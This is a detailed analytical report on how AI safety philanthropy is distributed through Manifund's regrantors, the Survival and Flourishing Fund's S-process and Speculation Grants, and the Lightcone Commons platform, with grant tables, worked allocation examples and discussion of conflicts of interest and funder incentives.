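Manifund's staff check that the grant is genuine, legal and within the charity's mission. According to its guidance for regrantors, Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but usually expects to defer to the regrantor. The recipient signs an agreement, receives the money in a Manifund account and withdraws it. When a grant is urgent, these steps can take less than a week from the regrantor's recommendation.

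In 2024, for example, the researcher Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update his survey of AI safety research. Two regrantors, Ryan Kidd and Neel Nanda (who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind), quickly gave $9,000, enough for a basic version. Richardson, who worked for Manifund, reports in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that other donors on the site added $12,000. Open Philanthropy contributed $5,000 after one of its staff saw the project in a forum post by Manifund. The survey came out that December and drew about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous edition. Leech did not make the polished version for policymakers included in his larger request, and put the spare money towards the next edition. Richardson thought the grant was good, but Nanda was less sure.

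Few grants attract much money from the public. In 2023, Manifund distributed about $2 million across 54 grants, and only $95,000 of it came from donors other than regrantors. A public proposal may help a founder more by giving larger funders something to read than by attracting public donations.

Publicity can also harm applicants. One early reader pointed to a proposal involving medical expenses, and another noted that people with unusual names would be easy to find by web search. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, estimated about a 30% chance of changing the policy within a year. Manifund still publishes everything and sends people with sensitive projects to other funders.

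### What the regrantors funded

The programme has run every year since 2023. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that by mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects. The grants totalled $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400 per grant and $25,400 per project.

The 2025 cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and gave away about $2 million in 146 grants:

| Regrantor | Main job | Grants | Total | Average |
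|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | 22 | $450,000 | $20,500 |
| Joel Becker | METR, later Anthropic | 11 | $351,000 | $31,900 |
| Ryan Kidd | MATS | 38 | $215,000 | $5,600 |
| Gavin Leech | Arb Research | 9 | $168,000 | $18,600 |
| Richard Ngo | Independent | 3 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic | 2 | $110,000 | $55,000 |
| Austin Chen | Manifund | 30 | $92,000 | $3,100 |
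| Seven others | Various | 31 | $478,000 | $15,400 |

Half of the grants were for about $6,000 or less, and the smallest were for $50. Kidd gave $600 to help someone present a poster in Tokyo and $502 to bring a researcher from China to a conference. Few large funders would process payments that small. But ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43% of the money.

Much of that went to organisations that other funders already knew. Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from Nanda. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue, received $135,000 from four. Together they received a quarter of the cycle's money. Another $212,000 went to Apart Research, which trains new researchers, and AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI. Regrantors praised the past work of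 both.

Six clearly new organisations also received a total of $212,000, or 11% of the total. Becker gave $150,000 of this to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney. Luthien, Coordinal Research and Wiser Human, all from Catalyze's first programme, received $45,000 in total. This was a seventh of the amount Catalyze credited to its circle. Most of the remaining money paid for individual research projects, software, events, videos and career changes, though some went to other established groups.

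Manifund had advertised the cycle as offering $5,000 to $50,000 for early-stage projects. The regrantors made many such grants, but six grants above $50,000 accounted for a third of the money. A new team can hope for $10,000 or $20,000 from Manifund's regrantors, but it can't count on a year's budget unless, like Lyptus, it finds one strong supporter.

### Who gets a budget

Manifund looks for regrantors with good judgement about projects and people, a skill it compares to hiring or investing in young companies. It also wants them to have time, ideally at least five hours a month, and to know places or subjects that other funders cover badly. It prefers people who can't already direct money easily. A week after the 2023 launch, Chen wrote in *what we're funding (week 1)* that 15 people had applied for budgets, and that Manifund had accepted two and shortlisted four.

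Well-regarded regrantors do not always make grants. Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu were among the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025, but none of them made a grant in that cycle. O'Gara was already a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and rarely considers grants below $200,000. Manifund had hoped a personal budget would let him make smaller, riskier grants.

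For 2026, Manifund published a wish list of 34 possible regrantors, sorted into categories such as past regrantors, AI company staff, investors, founders and policy specialists. It also included a college student on leave, because of the young people he knows. Many had agreed to take part, but others had not yet said whether they were interested. Funding all 34 at the suggested $50,000 each would cost $1.7 million.

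Manifund wants regrantors with good records to receive larger budgets, just as successful investors have more to invest next time. Nanda's total suggests that some regrantors do get more. It is less clear how a bad record affects a regrantor. Manifund said it was happy with all its past regrantors, with one possible exception that reads like a joke, and would welcome them back.

### The case for part-time grantmakers

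Manifund's case for giving through regrantors rather than an organisation with professional staff is that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". It argues that everyone has a limited network, so a researcher may know of a few excellent opportunities that a professional would never see. Finding more such researchers is also easier than hiring and managing more staff, and they can keep their research jobs. This matters because the people best able to judge AI safety work are often the ones doing it.

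Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work professionally. If 60 people directed the $1.85 billion that AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, each would be responsible for about $31 million. With 1,800 working hours a year, they could spend just under six hours on every $100,000. A regrantor who gives away $100,000 a year and works five hours a month can spend 60 hours on the same amount.

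This makes the claim plausible for small grants, but professionals don't divide their time in proportion to grant size, and they can spend a week on one $5 million grant. Hazell also stresses that they do much more than judge proposals. For example, they recruit founders for organisations that don't exist yet. A regrantor with five hours a month will struggle to do such work.

The claim also depends on what professional grantmakers are missing. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a staff shortage had held back its technical AI safety grants. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised to find few excellent projects ready for funding. Regrantors may still help by finding people before they have a project ready. In 2023, for example, Becker funded five weeks of work by Rob Long, an AI consciousness researcher who wasn't sure whether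 to ask for support.

In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote that knowing talented people had been "largely unimportant" to his grants. Only one came from asking his network for recommendations, and only the grant to Long came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that he had met too few people in person that year, and that part of a $50,000 budget was too little for some of the ideas his contacts might suggest. He hoped his network would be more useful later.

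Other regrantors' choices in the 2025 cycle suggest that unusual opportunities can run out. Nanda made 17 grants, averaging $12,500, before giving $200,000 to Forethought. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, had wanted to fund individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers. He later gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone, and acknowledged that he had not meant the budget for this.

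Those later grants may have been excellent. Two regrantors said Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders, so regrantors may have given to it because they disagreed with professional funders rather than because they lacked better ideas. But a donor who chooses a regrantor for their private knowledge benefits less from that knowledge when the money goes to a famous organisation. Manifund says large funders should already know about a group that has raised over $1 million.

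If regrantors usually make their best grants with their first $100,000, Manifund should generally prefer adding regrantors to increasing budgets. Its policy of giving more to successful regrantors makes sense only if some of them are so good that they spend their second or third $100,000 better than a newcomer would spend a first. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this. Manifund could compare each regrantor's early and late grants with small grants that professionals made in the same months, using judges who don't know who chose each grant.

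Donors can also combine amateurs and professionals. One reader of the 2023 announcement, who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, suggested that a full-time investigator gather information about teams for all the regrantors. He also preferred to average several people's votes, as his fund did. Chen was open to shared research but thought speed should take priority for small grants, perhaps those below $20,000.

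Regrantors already influence each other without voting. In the 2025 cycle, 25 projects received money from at least two regrantors, and these projects received nearly two-thirds of the total. Manifund presents this as an advantage. In its example, two regrantors added money to the first Timaeus proposal because Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had endorsed it. An expert's endorsement is useful, but when regrantors follow one another, the programme loses some of the variety that justifies having many of them.

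Regrantors can be useful to a donor even if they are no better than professional grantmakers on average, because they can pay for a plane ticket within days or support someone too early for a larger funder. The case for using them is much weaker for a $200,000 grant to an established organisation, because a professional would have the time and information to judge it.

### Friends, colleagues and employers

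People who know a project well often have a personal interest in it. Manifund accepts this and sometimes encourages it. It says it would rather Hubinger fund researchers he mentors at MATS than MATS itself, because the researchers have less money and are less visible. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, who later founded Timaeus, and Richardson called the Timaeus grant "the sweet spot for regranting" because donors benefited from what Hubinger knew privately.

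In May 2026 Nanda gave $19,000 to a MATS project with his first name in the title, which he was probably supervising. If so, he may have been the best-informed person to fund it, because a mentor can judge a student better than a stranger can. He may also have been one of the least impartial, because a mentor may like the student or want more people to work on the mentor's favourite ideas.

Many of the ties are between regrantors. Leech received money from Nanda and Kidd in 2024, then joined them as a regrantor in 2025. Kidd, Nanda and Chen each gave $5,000 to the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, while Thomas Larsen, another regrantor, was a researcher on that team. Bringing successful grantees into the programme rewards good work, but it also means that the people who judge the field increasingly owe each other favours.

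Manifund lets regrantors fund projects they advise or are otherwise involved in, but holds those grants to a stricter standard. It generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries. The stricter standard depends on a reviewer who has no stake in the grant, but Manifund has a staff of about two. Chen approved AI Digest's proposal and gave it $10,000 in the same comment. He made 30 grants in the cycle, more than anyone except Kidd.

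The sharpest public dispute was about Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's first engineer and Chen's partner. She and Chen each received a $50,000 budget when the programme began. An anonymous reader objected that she was young, had no record as a grantmaker and was Chen's girlfriend. Chen replied that they had recently married, that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her, and that they both needed budgets to understand the website as its users did. Readers suggested that $5,000 or $10,000 would be enough for that, but Chen said $10,000 would cover only one typical grant. He asked critics to judge her grants instead of how the arrangement looked. Weinberg later helped fund Timaeus, so her judgement looks better now than her critics feared, but that doesn't show that Chen's decision to give his wife a $50,000 budget was sound when he made it.

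In this dispute, publicity let a stranger notice the connection, which Chen then had to explain, and let donors decide whether they were satisfied. Catalyze's regrantors are unnamed, so nobody could raise a similar objection to them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest works less well when nobody has to act on it. Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000 and wrote that she worked at the AI Futures Project, which was collaborating with Lightcone. Larsen, who also works at the AI Futures Project, gave Lightcone another $10,000 and noted a conflict too. Their grants made up 44% of what Lightcone received from regrantors in the cycle. Both may have been right that Lightcone deserved the money, but readers learned of the connection as the money was being committed, and no independent regrantor had to agree to the grants.

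Supporters also write most of the public comments. A regrantor who turns a project down has little reason to explain why in front of the founder and future colleagues, so readers see several people praising a project but can't tell how many others looked at it and declined. Some supporters write little. Manifund's summary of the largest projects, for example, gives no reason for Mangla's $30,000 grant to a group studying how AI systems might coordinate without communicating.

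Staff of AI companies have a different conflict of interest. Nanda and Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, together directed $560,000 in the 2025 cycle, or 28% of the money. They know which research is useful to people who build advanced AI, which is hard to learn elsewhere. But they also have colleagues, salaries and perhaps shares to consider when a proposal would restrict or embarrass their employers.

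Their grants don't show whether this affects their choices. Kidd gave $10,000 to a campaign for an AI treaty between the United States and China and $5,000 to Evitable, a new nonprofit that warns the public about AI. Neither Nanda nor Perez funded those projects, though Nanda gave $8,000 to a TikTok channel about AI safety. The sums are small, and Nanda and Perez are technical researchers who would probably prefer technical work wherever they were employed. A cautious donor can still choose regrantors who don't work at AI companies to fund projects that criticise those companies. Some funders also restrict who can donate to them. Manifund notes that the Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

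When a regrantor has a close tie to a project, Manifund could require a second regrantor without one to put in some of the money. This would deal with many of these cases. It would slow down a few grants, but most large ones already have several supporters.

### New money in 2026

For 2026, Manifund wanted to raise at least $2 million, enough to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each and add to the budgets of those who did well. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others, leaving up to $1 million for budget increases. Donors can support the whole programme, choose particular regrantors or nominate their own. Manifund asks them for 5% towards its costs.

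Manifund also began asking AI company employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets. Many of its best regrantors had worked at these companies, but until recently most of their wealth was in shares they couldn't sell. AI researcher Leo Gao had tested the idea with a programme of microgrants for unusual, ambitious projects. He had made ten grants of $10,000 by the summer of 2026, and Manifund handled the payments.

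Anyone with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can apply to be a self-funded regrantor. They choose the grants, and Manifund arranges agreements, fiscal sponsorship and bank transfers. This especially helps people who give from a donor-advised fund, since most such funds pay only established charities. Manifund's checks on grants still matter when the money is the regrantor's own, because the donation is tax-deductible only if the charity controls it.

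Self-funded regrantors can also make loans and investments. If a company repays a loan or is sold, the proceeds normally return to the regrantor's Manifund account for further grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has used Manifund to lend $400,000 to Ink & Switch, a research lab, and to invest $350,000 in Seldon, the programme that Luthien joined on becoming a company.

Letting rich regrantors fund their own grants reduces Manifund's dependence on one donor, but those who work at AI companies are likely to gain and lose money together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's largest individual donors also have much of their wealth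 tied to AI.

The Falcon Fund, launched in April 2026, gives one regrantor a larger role. Marcus Abramovitch, a former hedge fund manager, leads it and aims to decide on applications within a week. In September he renewed the call for applications with $500,000 to give, mainly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000. By then the fund had made five grants totaling $140,000. It can offer a new team more than most Manifund regrantors can, but a founder he turns down has no other regrantor at the fund to ask.

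By 1 November 2026, Manifund had moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects that year across its whole platform, including but not limited to regranting. The Tactical Opportunities Fund accounts for $2.77 million of that total, so a founder who gets a large grant through Manifund may have persuaded a professional fund rather than a regrantor.

### The grantmaking.ai round

In July 2026 Manifund handled payments for a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects looking for money. One donor, Anton Makiievskyi, supplied the whole amount. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, applicants could receive $5,000 to $50,000 without a legal entity. Winners had to post public updates every quarter. Three Manifund regrantors, Leech, Kidd and Abramovitch, reviewed the proposals.

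The round drew 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received grants averaging $30,303. The success rate was 5.7%, and the round granted about $1,700 per application received, close to the India Animal Welfare Funding Circle's $1,900.

The reviewers had only 15 days between the priority deadline and the final decisions, and spending ten minutes on every application that passed the first screen would have taken each of them 73 hours. They could also see each other's reviews. A reader suggested collecting first impressions privately to keep reviewers from copying one another or favouring familiar names. The organisers had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for this round.

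At the average grant size, funding all 91 endorsed projects would have cost about $2.8 million. One busy reviewer's endorsement is not a decision to fund, but the gap suggests that small projects were still short of money, even while Coefficient Giving struggled to find founders for large ones. The organisers had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In August they said they had many ideas for the future, but by November they had not announced a second round.

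## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has several evaluators judge the same applications, then uses software to work out all the grants together, whereas Manifund's regrantors each decide alone how to spend their budgets. SFF does this mainly for one donor, Jaan Tallinn, though Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026. It gave $2.0 million in its late 2019 round and recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its 2026 Main Round. Most of the money goes to AI projects. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) lists about $29 million for AI out of the $34.33 million recommended that year. In July 2026 a new platform, Lightcone Commons, opened a version of SFF's method to other large donors.

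### From judgements to grants

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "Simulation". SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* explains that the funders first agree on four to twelve evaluators, called Recommenders. For each application they might fund, Recommenders draw a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The simplest curve needs only the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would achieve nothing. The units don't matter, because the software compares a Recommender's figures only with that Recommender's other figures.

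Suppose an evaluator rates the first dollar to Team A at 10 and the first dollar to Team B at 5, and thinks A could use up to $200,000 and B up to $100,000. If the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero, the next dollar to A is worth 10 × (1 − *x*/200,000) once A has received *x* dollars. The software hands out the evaluator's money in small steps, each to the team where the next dollar is worth most. A gets the first $100,000, after which its next dollar is worth 5, the same as B's first. The teams then share any further money equally. An evaluator with $140,000 gives A $120,000 and B $20,000, and the next dollar to either would be worth 4.

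A second evaluator also has $140,000 and agrees about A, but sees no value in B and rates Team C exactly as the first evaluator rates B. The software allocates money from each evaluator in turn, taking into account what the other has already given.

| Team | First evaluator alone | Second evaluator alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120,000 | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| B | $20,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
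| C | $0 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Because the evaluators fund A together, each pays $80,000 towards it instead of $120,000, which leaves $60,000 instead of $20,000 for the team that only that evaluator likes.

The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators. Tallinn lets the evaluator he trusts most direct his first dollars, until he thinks another evaluator would do as much good with the next dollar. Meanwhile the evaluators meet, read each other's notes and revise their curves. Nobody knows until the end how much money each evaluator will direct, and the funders have the final say on every grant.

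The curves also show where extra money would go. In its *Further Funding Opportunities*, SFF (2025) simulated adding $5 million or $15 million to that year's round. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, would have received $220,000 of the smaller sum and $1.21 million of the larger. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, would have received $780,000 and $950,000. A donor giving after the round could use these figures to continue where Tallinn had stopped.

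The method works poorly for teams that need a minimum amount to start, because it assumes that each additional dollar does less good than the last. In the hypothetical Catalyze round, Team C could do nothing with less than $100,000. Evaluators have to notice such cases and correct for them.

The curves can also reward large requests. In the example, A stops receiving money when its next dollar is worth 4, which happens at 60% of the amount it could use. If A asked for $400,000 instead of $200,000, and an evaluator accepted that figure as the amount it could use, A would get $240,000 instead of $120,000 at the same cut-off, even though its work would be no better.

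### Enthusiasts and averages

An evaluator who likes a project can fund it even if all the others dislike it. To give some weight to broad agreement, SFF adds a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves are the average of everyone else's. The 2025 round also had three tracks: a Main Track with six evaluators, and Freedom and Fairness tracks with three each. SFF (2025) breaks down its recommendations by who made them:

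| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

MIRI, one of the oldest AI alignment groups, got 97% of its recommendation from the three Freedom Track evaluators. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got nearly three quarters of its recommendation from the simulated average, so it probably had many mild supporters. The average accounted for about 10% of all the money in 2025 and 16% in 2026. SFF therefore relies mostly on enthusiasts, as Karnofsky would advise, and uses the average to support projects that many people like but nobody ranks first.

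Catalyze Impact was one of the enthusiasts' choices. SFF recommended $74,000 for it in 2025, all from the Freedom Track. SFF recommended $128,000 for Live Theory, which came from Catalyze's first programme, but $70,000 of that was a matching pledge that Tallinn would pay only if other donors also gave.

The track names don't reliably show where the money goes, because evaluators can fund applications from any track. SFF expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but it recommended $13.99 million. SFF repeated the estimate for 2026, and the track recommended $31.22 million, nearly half of the round.

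### Speculation Grants

S-process rounds take months, so SFF also lets about 40 people approve faster grants on their own. These "Speculators" typically have a budget of $400,000 each, though the average is around $500,000. SFF (2025) puts their combined budget, all of it from Tallinn, at about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. A founder fills in the full application for the next round and may hear from a Speculator within a week, though SFF promises no date. Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026.

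SFF subtracts a Speculation Grant from the amount recommended for the team in the next round. A team that has received $50,000 and is then recommended for $200,000 gets another $150,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the team keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more.

Speculators' budgets grow or shrink depending on what the evaluators think of their grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to the Beta Institute. The next round's evaluators judge that this grant did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had been as valuable as the best one in the round. Tallinn decides how much to return to Speculators' budgets, which in this example comes to three times the judged value of their grants. Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, which raises her budget from $150,000 to $249,000.

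At that rate, Alice would have recovered what she spent if the evaluators had valued her grant at $16,700, or a third as much per dollar as the best grant. At a rate of one, even a very good grant would shrink her budget, because SFF never values a grant at more than it cost. Her budget therefore depends on Tallinn's generosity as well as her judgement.

This system rewards Speculators for predicting what the evaluators will like, much as the Future Fund rewarded regrantors for finding projects it later supported. Alice can still fund something the evaluators will dislike, but she will have less to give next time. If she is also an evaluator, SFF leaves out her own ratings when it values her grants.

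In 2025, Speculators had already paid out $6.15 million of the $34.33 million that the round recommended, and only $0.59 million beyond the recommended amounts. This suggests that they agreed closely with the evaluators. But the $0.59 million equals the excess at seven organisations for which the round recommended less than Speculators had given, so it seems to leave out any organisation that received a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation, which would be the clearest sign of disagreement.

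A Speculation Grant also guarantees that the evaluators will consider the application. Manifund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, although evaluators can add others themselves. Some of these grants are useful mainly because they get the application evaluated. Principles of Intelligence, a research group also known as PIBBSS, received $20,000 from Speculators, then a recommendation for just over $1 million in the 2025 round, nearly all of it as a matching pledge. A new team needs the support of only one of the 40 Speculators, but without it the team will probably never reach the evaluators.

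New teams are also more likely to get a Speculation Grant than a typical grant from the round. Grants in the 2026 Main Round averaged about $550,000, which is more than most organisations in Catalyze's first programme sought.

### How Lightcone Commons works

Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, helped develop the S-process and Speculation Grants. In 2023 his team's software also supported Lightspeed Grants, which organised $9.62 million in grants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes "venture grants", which evaluators made before the round ended. The evaluators' budgets later rose or fell depending on the results.

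Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) opens this kind of process to anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year and has a substantial chance of giving $50,000 in the coming round. Like Catalyze's circle, it lets donors choose grants themselves or defer to others, but its minimum is much higher than Catalyze's $15,000 a year, and it accepts established organisations as well as new ones.

Each funder and evaluator writes a "funding order", which describes how they would spend the money if nobody else were giving. For example, an evaluator might fund Project Alpha until another dollar would do as much good at Project Beta, then fund both until Project Gamma is equally good. A funder can put evaluators in the order too, giving to Alice until her recommendations are only as good as Bob's. When anyone changes an order or a budget, the software recalculates all the grants.

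Habryka estimates that a funder needs two or three hours for a round if they bring a trusted evaluator, about ten if they choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about fifty if they pick grants directly. Catalyze expects its members to spend two to ten hours, but they have only a handful of proposals to consider. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise, while SFF expects them to look at every application.

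Funders commit no money in advance and can leave at any time before the round closes. At the end, each funder sees the proposed grants and can respond if another changes anything. Once all have approved their allocations, they promise to pay within two months. Habryka bars anyone who breaks the promise from future rounds and tries to find a replacement funder. The threat of a ban matters much less to someone who plans to give only once.

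Lightcone Commons charges 5% on top of each grant, so a $100,000 grant costs $105,000. It keeps 3% and pays 2% to the evaluators who directed the money. Funders who move large amounts pay a lower rate.

To help teams that can't wait for a round, funders can give budgets to "direct grantors", who make grants immediately. If a direct grantor gives a team $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that team goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round allocates $60,000, the team receives the other $50,000. If it allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller unless a funder tops it up. Direct grantors therefore have the same reason as Speculators to favour projects that the evaluators will like. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but wants most successful applicants in later rounds to get some money within one or two weeks.

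The application has only four required sections. A screening team reads each application as it arrives, and staff rate it from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. One reader asked whether these ratings would steer money toward the projects staff prefer. Evaluators can ignore the stars, but with hundreds of applications and limited time, many will probably start with the ones staff rated highly.

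Habryka selects most of the evaluators and is one himself. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, collects the platform fee and also raises money from some of the same donors, including $1.31 million that SFF recommended for it in 2025. Funders can reduce their dependence on him by bringing their own evaluators, which he encourages.

### Who pays when two donors want the same project

When two funders want to support the same grant, Lightcone Commons splits the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. A funder giving away $1 million and another giving away $250,000 would pay $80,000 and $20,000 of a $100,000 grant. If the smaller funder wants the project to have $150,000 and the larger one wants to stop at $100,000, the smaller funder pays the extra $50,000 alone, for a total of $70,000.

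Without such a rule, each donor might wait for the other to pay. Suppose both think the $100,000 project would do as much good as $150,000 spent on their next-best option. The table shows how much each gains, measured in money spent on that option:

| Who pays | Larger funder's gain | Smaller funder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Larger funder alone | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Smaller funder alone | $150,000 | $50,000 |
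| Both, split 80 to 20 | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |

Each funder does best if the other pays for everything, so both have a reason to hold back. If both do, the project gets nothing. Splitting the cost produces the same combined gain as having one funder pay, but neither has to give in first. Circles settle who pays how much by discussion, which becomes harder with hundreds of applications and a dozen changing budgets.

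Tallinn used a different solution in the first round. He offered $10 million on condition that other funders supplied another $10 million. The other offers at launch came to about $14.3 million, including at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. If those two had withdrawn without being replaced, at most about $9.3 million would have remained, and Tallinn could have withdrawn too. A condition like this encourages others to give, but it also means that the withdrawal of $5 million can lead to the loss of another $10 million.

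### Can a funder gain by hiding a preference?

The rule gives funders some reason to be dishonest. The smaller funder could leave the project out of its order, let the larger one pay the full $100,000, and spend the $20,000 it saves on something else. But if the larger funder then decides not to pay, the project gets nothing. Given the gains in the table, hiding the preference is worthwhile for the smaller funder only if the larger one is more than 130/150, or about 87%, likely to pay.

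The larger funder would save more by hiding its preference, so it should do so if the chance that the smaller one pays is above 70/150, or 47%. But the smaller funder would have to spend 40% of its budget on one grant, which few donors would do. The larger funder therefore has less reason than the smaller one to expect the other to pay.

Evaluators gain less by hiding their interest in a project when it can always use a little more money. In the earlier example with Teams A, B and C, suppose the first evaluator pretends to see no value in A. The second evaluator then gives A $120,000, which leaves A with $40,000 less than if both had been honest. B gets $40,000 more, but the extra money does it little good. By the first evaluator's own ratings, the money A loses is worth 3 per dollar on average, and the money B gains is worth 1. The first evaluator has $40,000 left over, and would need to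 find a use for it worth 2 per dollar to break even.

A funder could also hide part of its budget. If the funder with $1 million brings only $250,000 to the round and spends the rest elsewhere, its share of the $100,000 grant falls from 80% to 50%, which saves it $30,000. But it gives up the chance to share the cost of grants it makes outside the round.

Evaluators' orders are visible to all funders by default, and everyone can respond to last-minute changes, so it is hard for a funder to drop a project unnoticed. But if a funder never showed interest in the project, the others have no change to notice. Lightcone Commons therefore depends partly on donors wanting to keep working together, although under the rule, a funder who is honest about their interest pays much less than if one of them had to pay for everything.

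Leaving a project to another funder can be honest. An evaluator from SFF's 2026 round writes in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, is often happy for flexible donors to skip organisations it fully funds and support good projects it can't fund. The evaluator thought SFF's evaluators gave this too little attention. If they recommend money for an organisation that Good Ventures would have funded anyway, the main effect may be to save Good Ventures money.

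### SFF's difficult 2026

The 2026 Main Round had around 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. SFF told evaluators to expect about 30 hours of work, and they had to form opinions on at least 50 proposals. That allowed an average of about 36 minutes for each of the 50, assuming they spent no time on meetings or the other 150.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator's critique, reports that the required work alone took much more than 30 hours. At one stage, evaluators had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and rate their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. The evaluator probably read none in full, lost notes to software faults, and thought several colleagues had drawn curves that didn't match their views. One colleague's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. Another evaluator, who suspected they were that colleague,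 said the limit made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

SFF's software team confirmed that the author had lost some text in four notes. It said that evaluators did divide up the proposals, contrary to the author's impression, and that a shorter application would attract more low-effort submissions. Lightcone Commons is testing that trade-off with a shorter application that has four required sections. The author still thought SFF's grants were moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

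Evaluators also disagreed with the organisers about what they could fund. During the round, SFF introduced eligibility policies, partly to avoid funding many "advocacy" projects, which the author found confusing. In September Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, acknowledged that this had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said the company had declined to handle some grants that evaluators recommended. Manifund reports that the company doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

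Donors may reasonably refuse to fund such work, but the S-process is supposed to let them choose whose judgement to trust. If the intermediary company also rejects grants, founders need to know its criteria before they apply, and evaluators need to know them before they spend hours on an application.

SFF also set up an Advisory Organizations Panel to comment on proposed grants when people disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Nine outside organisations each considered 30 to 35 proposed grants and gave a positive or negative opinion or abstained. SFF says that the panel cannot approve or veto grants and that earlier messages wrongly implied it could. A second opinion is sensible when one enthusiast can fund a harmful project, but these advisers have their own interests. SFF has named four of them, and three, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American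 Innovation, had received funding recommendations from it in 2025, so they may be commenting on organisations that compete with them for the same money.

SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. The total was more than double the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate, though revisions soon reduced it by about $1.4 million. Three days after publication, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, saying it had learned of public statements by him that it found objectionable and "contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommendation. SFF warns applicants that recommendations may change, and this case shows why founders shouldn't treat one as guaranteed funding.

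Lightcone Commons, by contrast, doesn't let funders or evaluators block someone else's grant. Habryka can refuse to send money through his own charity or company, but the funder can still pay the applicant directly. This avoids the confusion of SFF's round but offers less protection against the unilateralist's curse. By November the platform had confirmed fifteen evaluators. In the earlier model, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent judges would fund the bad project is about 93%. Open debate should lower that figure if evaluators change their minds when colleagues point out a danger, but taking part in the debates is optional.

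### The first Lightcone Commons round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By 12 October, Nathan Young, one of the evaluators, thought it would be around $50 million, and the platform's later figure was about $45 million. The Long-Term Future Fund contributed about $2 million. Manifund names Tallinn and Moskovitz among the funders but gives no final amount for either, so it is unclear who supplied the increase. At launch, the two had offered about $15 million of the $24.3 million total. If they still provide most of the money, many teams that apply to both SFF and Lightcone Commons are asking the same two people for money through different evaluators.

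That can still help founders, because a new set of evaluators may like a project the others missed. But it offers little protection if Tallinn or Moskovitz loses money or changes his mind about AI safety.

At the full rate, a $45 million round would pay evaluators up to $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen. Habryka estimates that a new evaluator's first round takes at least 60 to 80 hours. The pay may attract good people who are too busy to work unpaid. It also gives evaluators a reason to seek funders' trust, whether by explaining their choices well or by recommending what funders already like.

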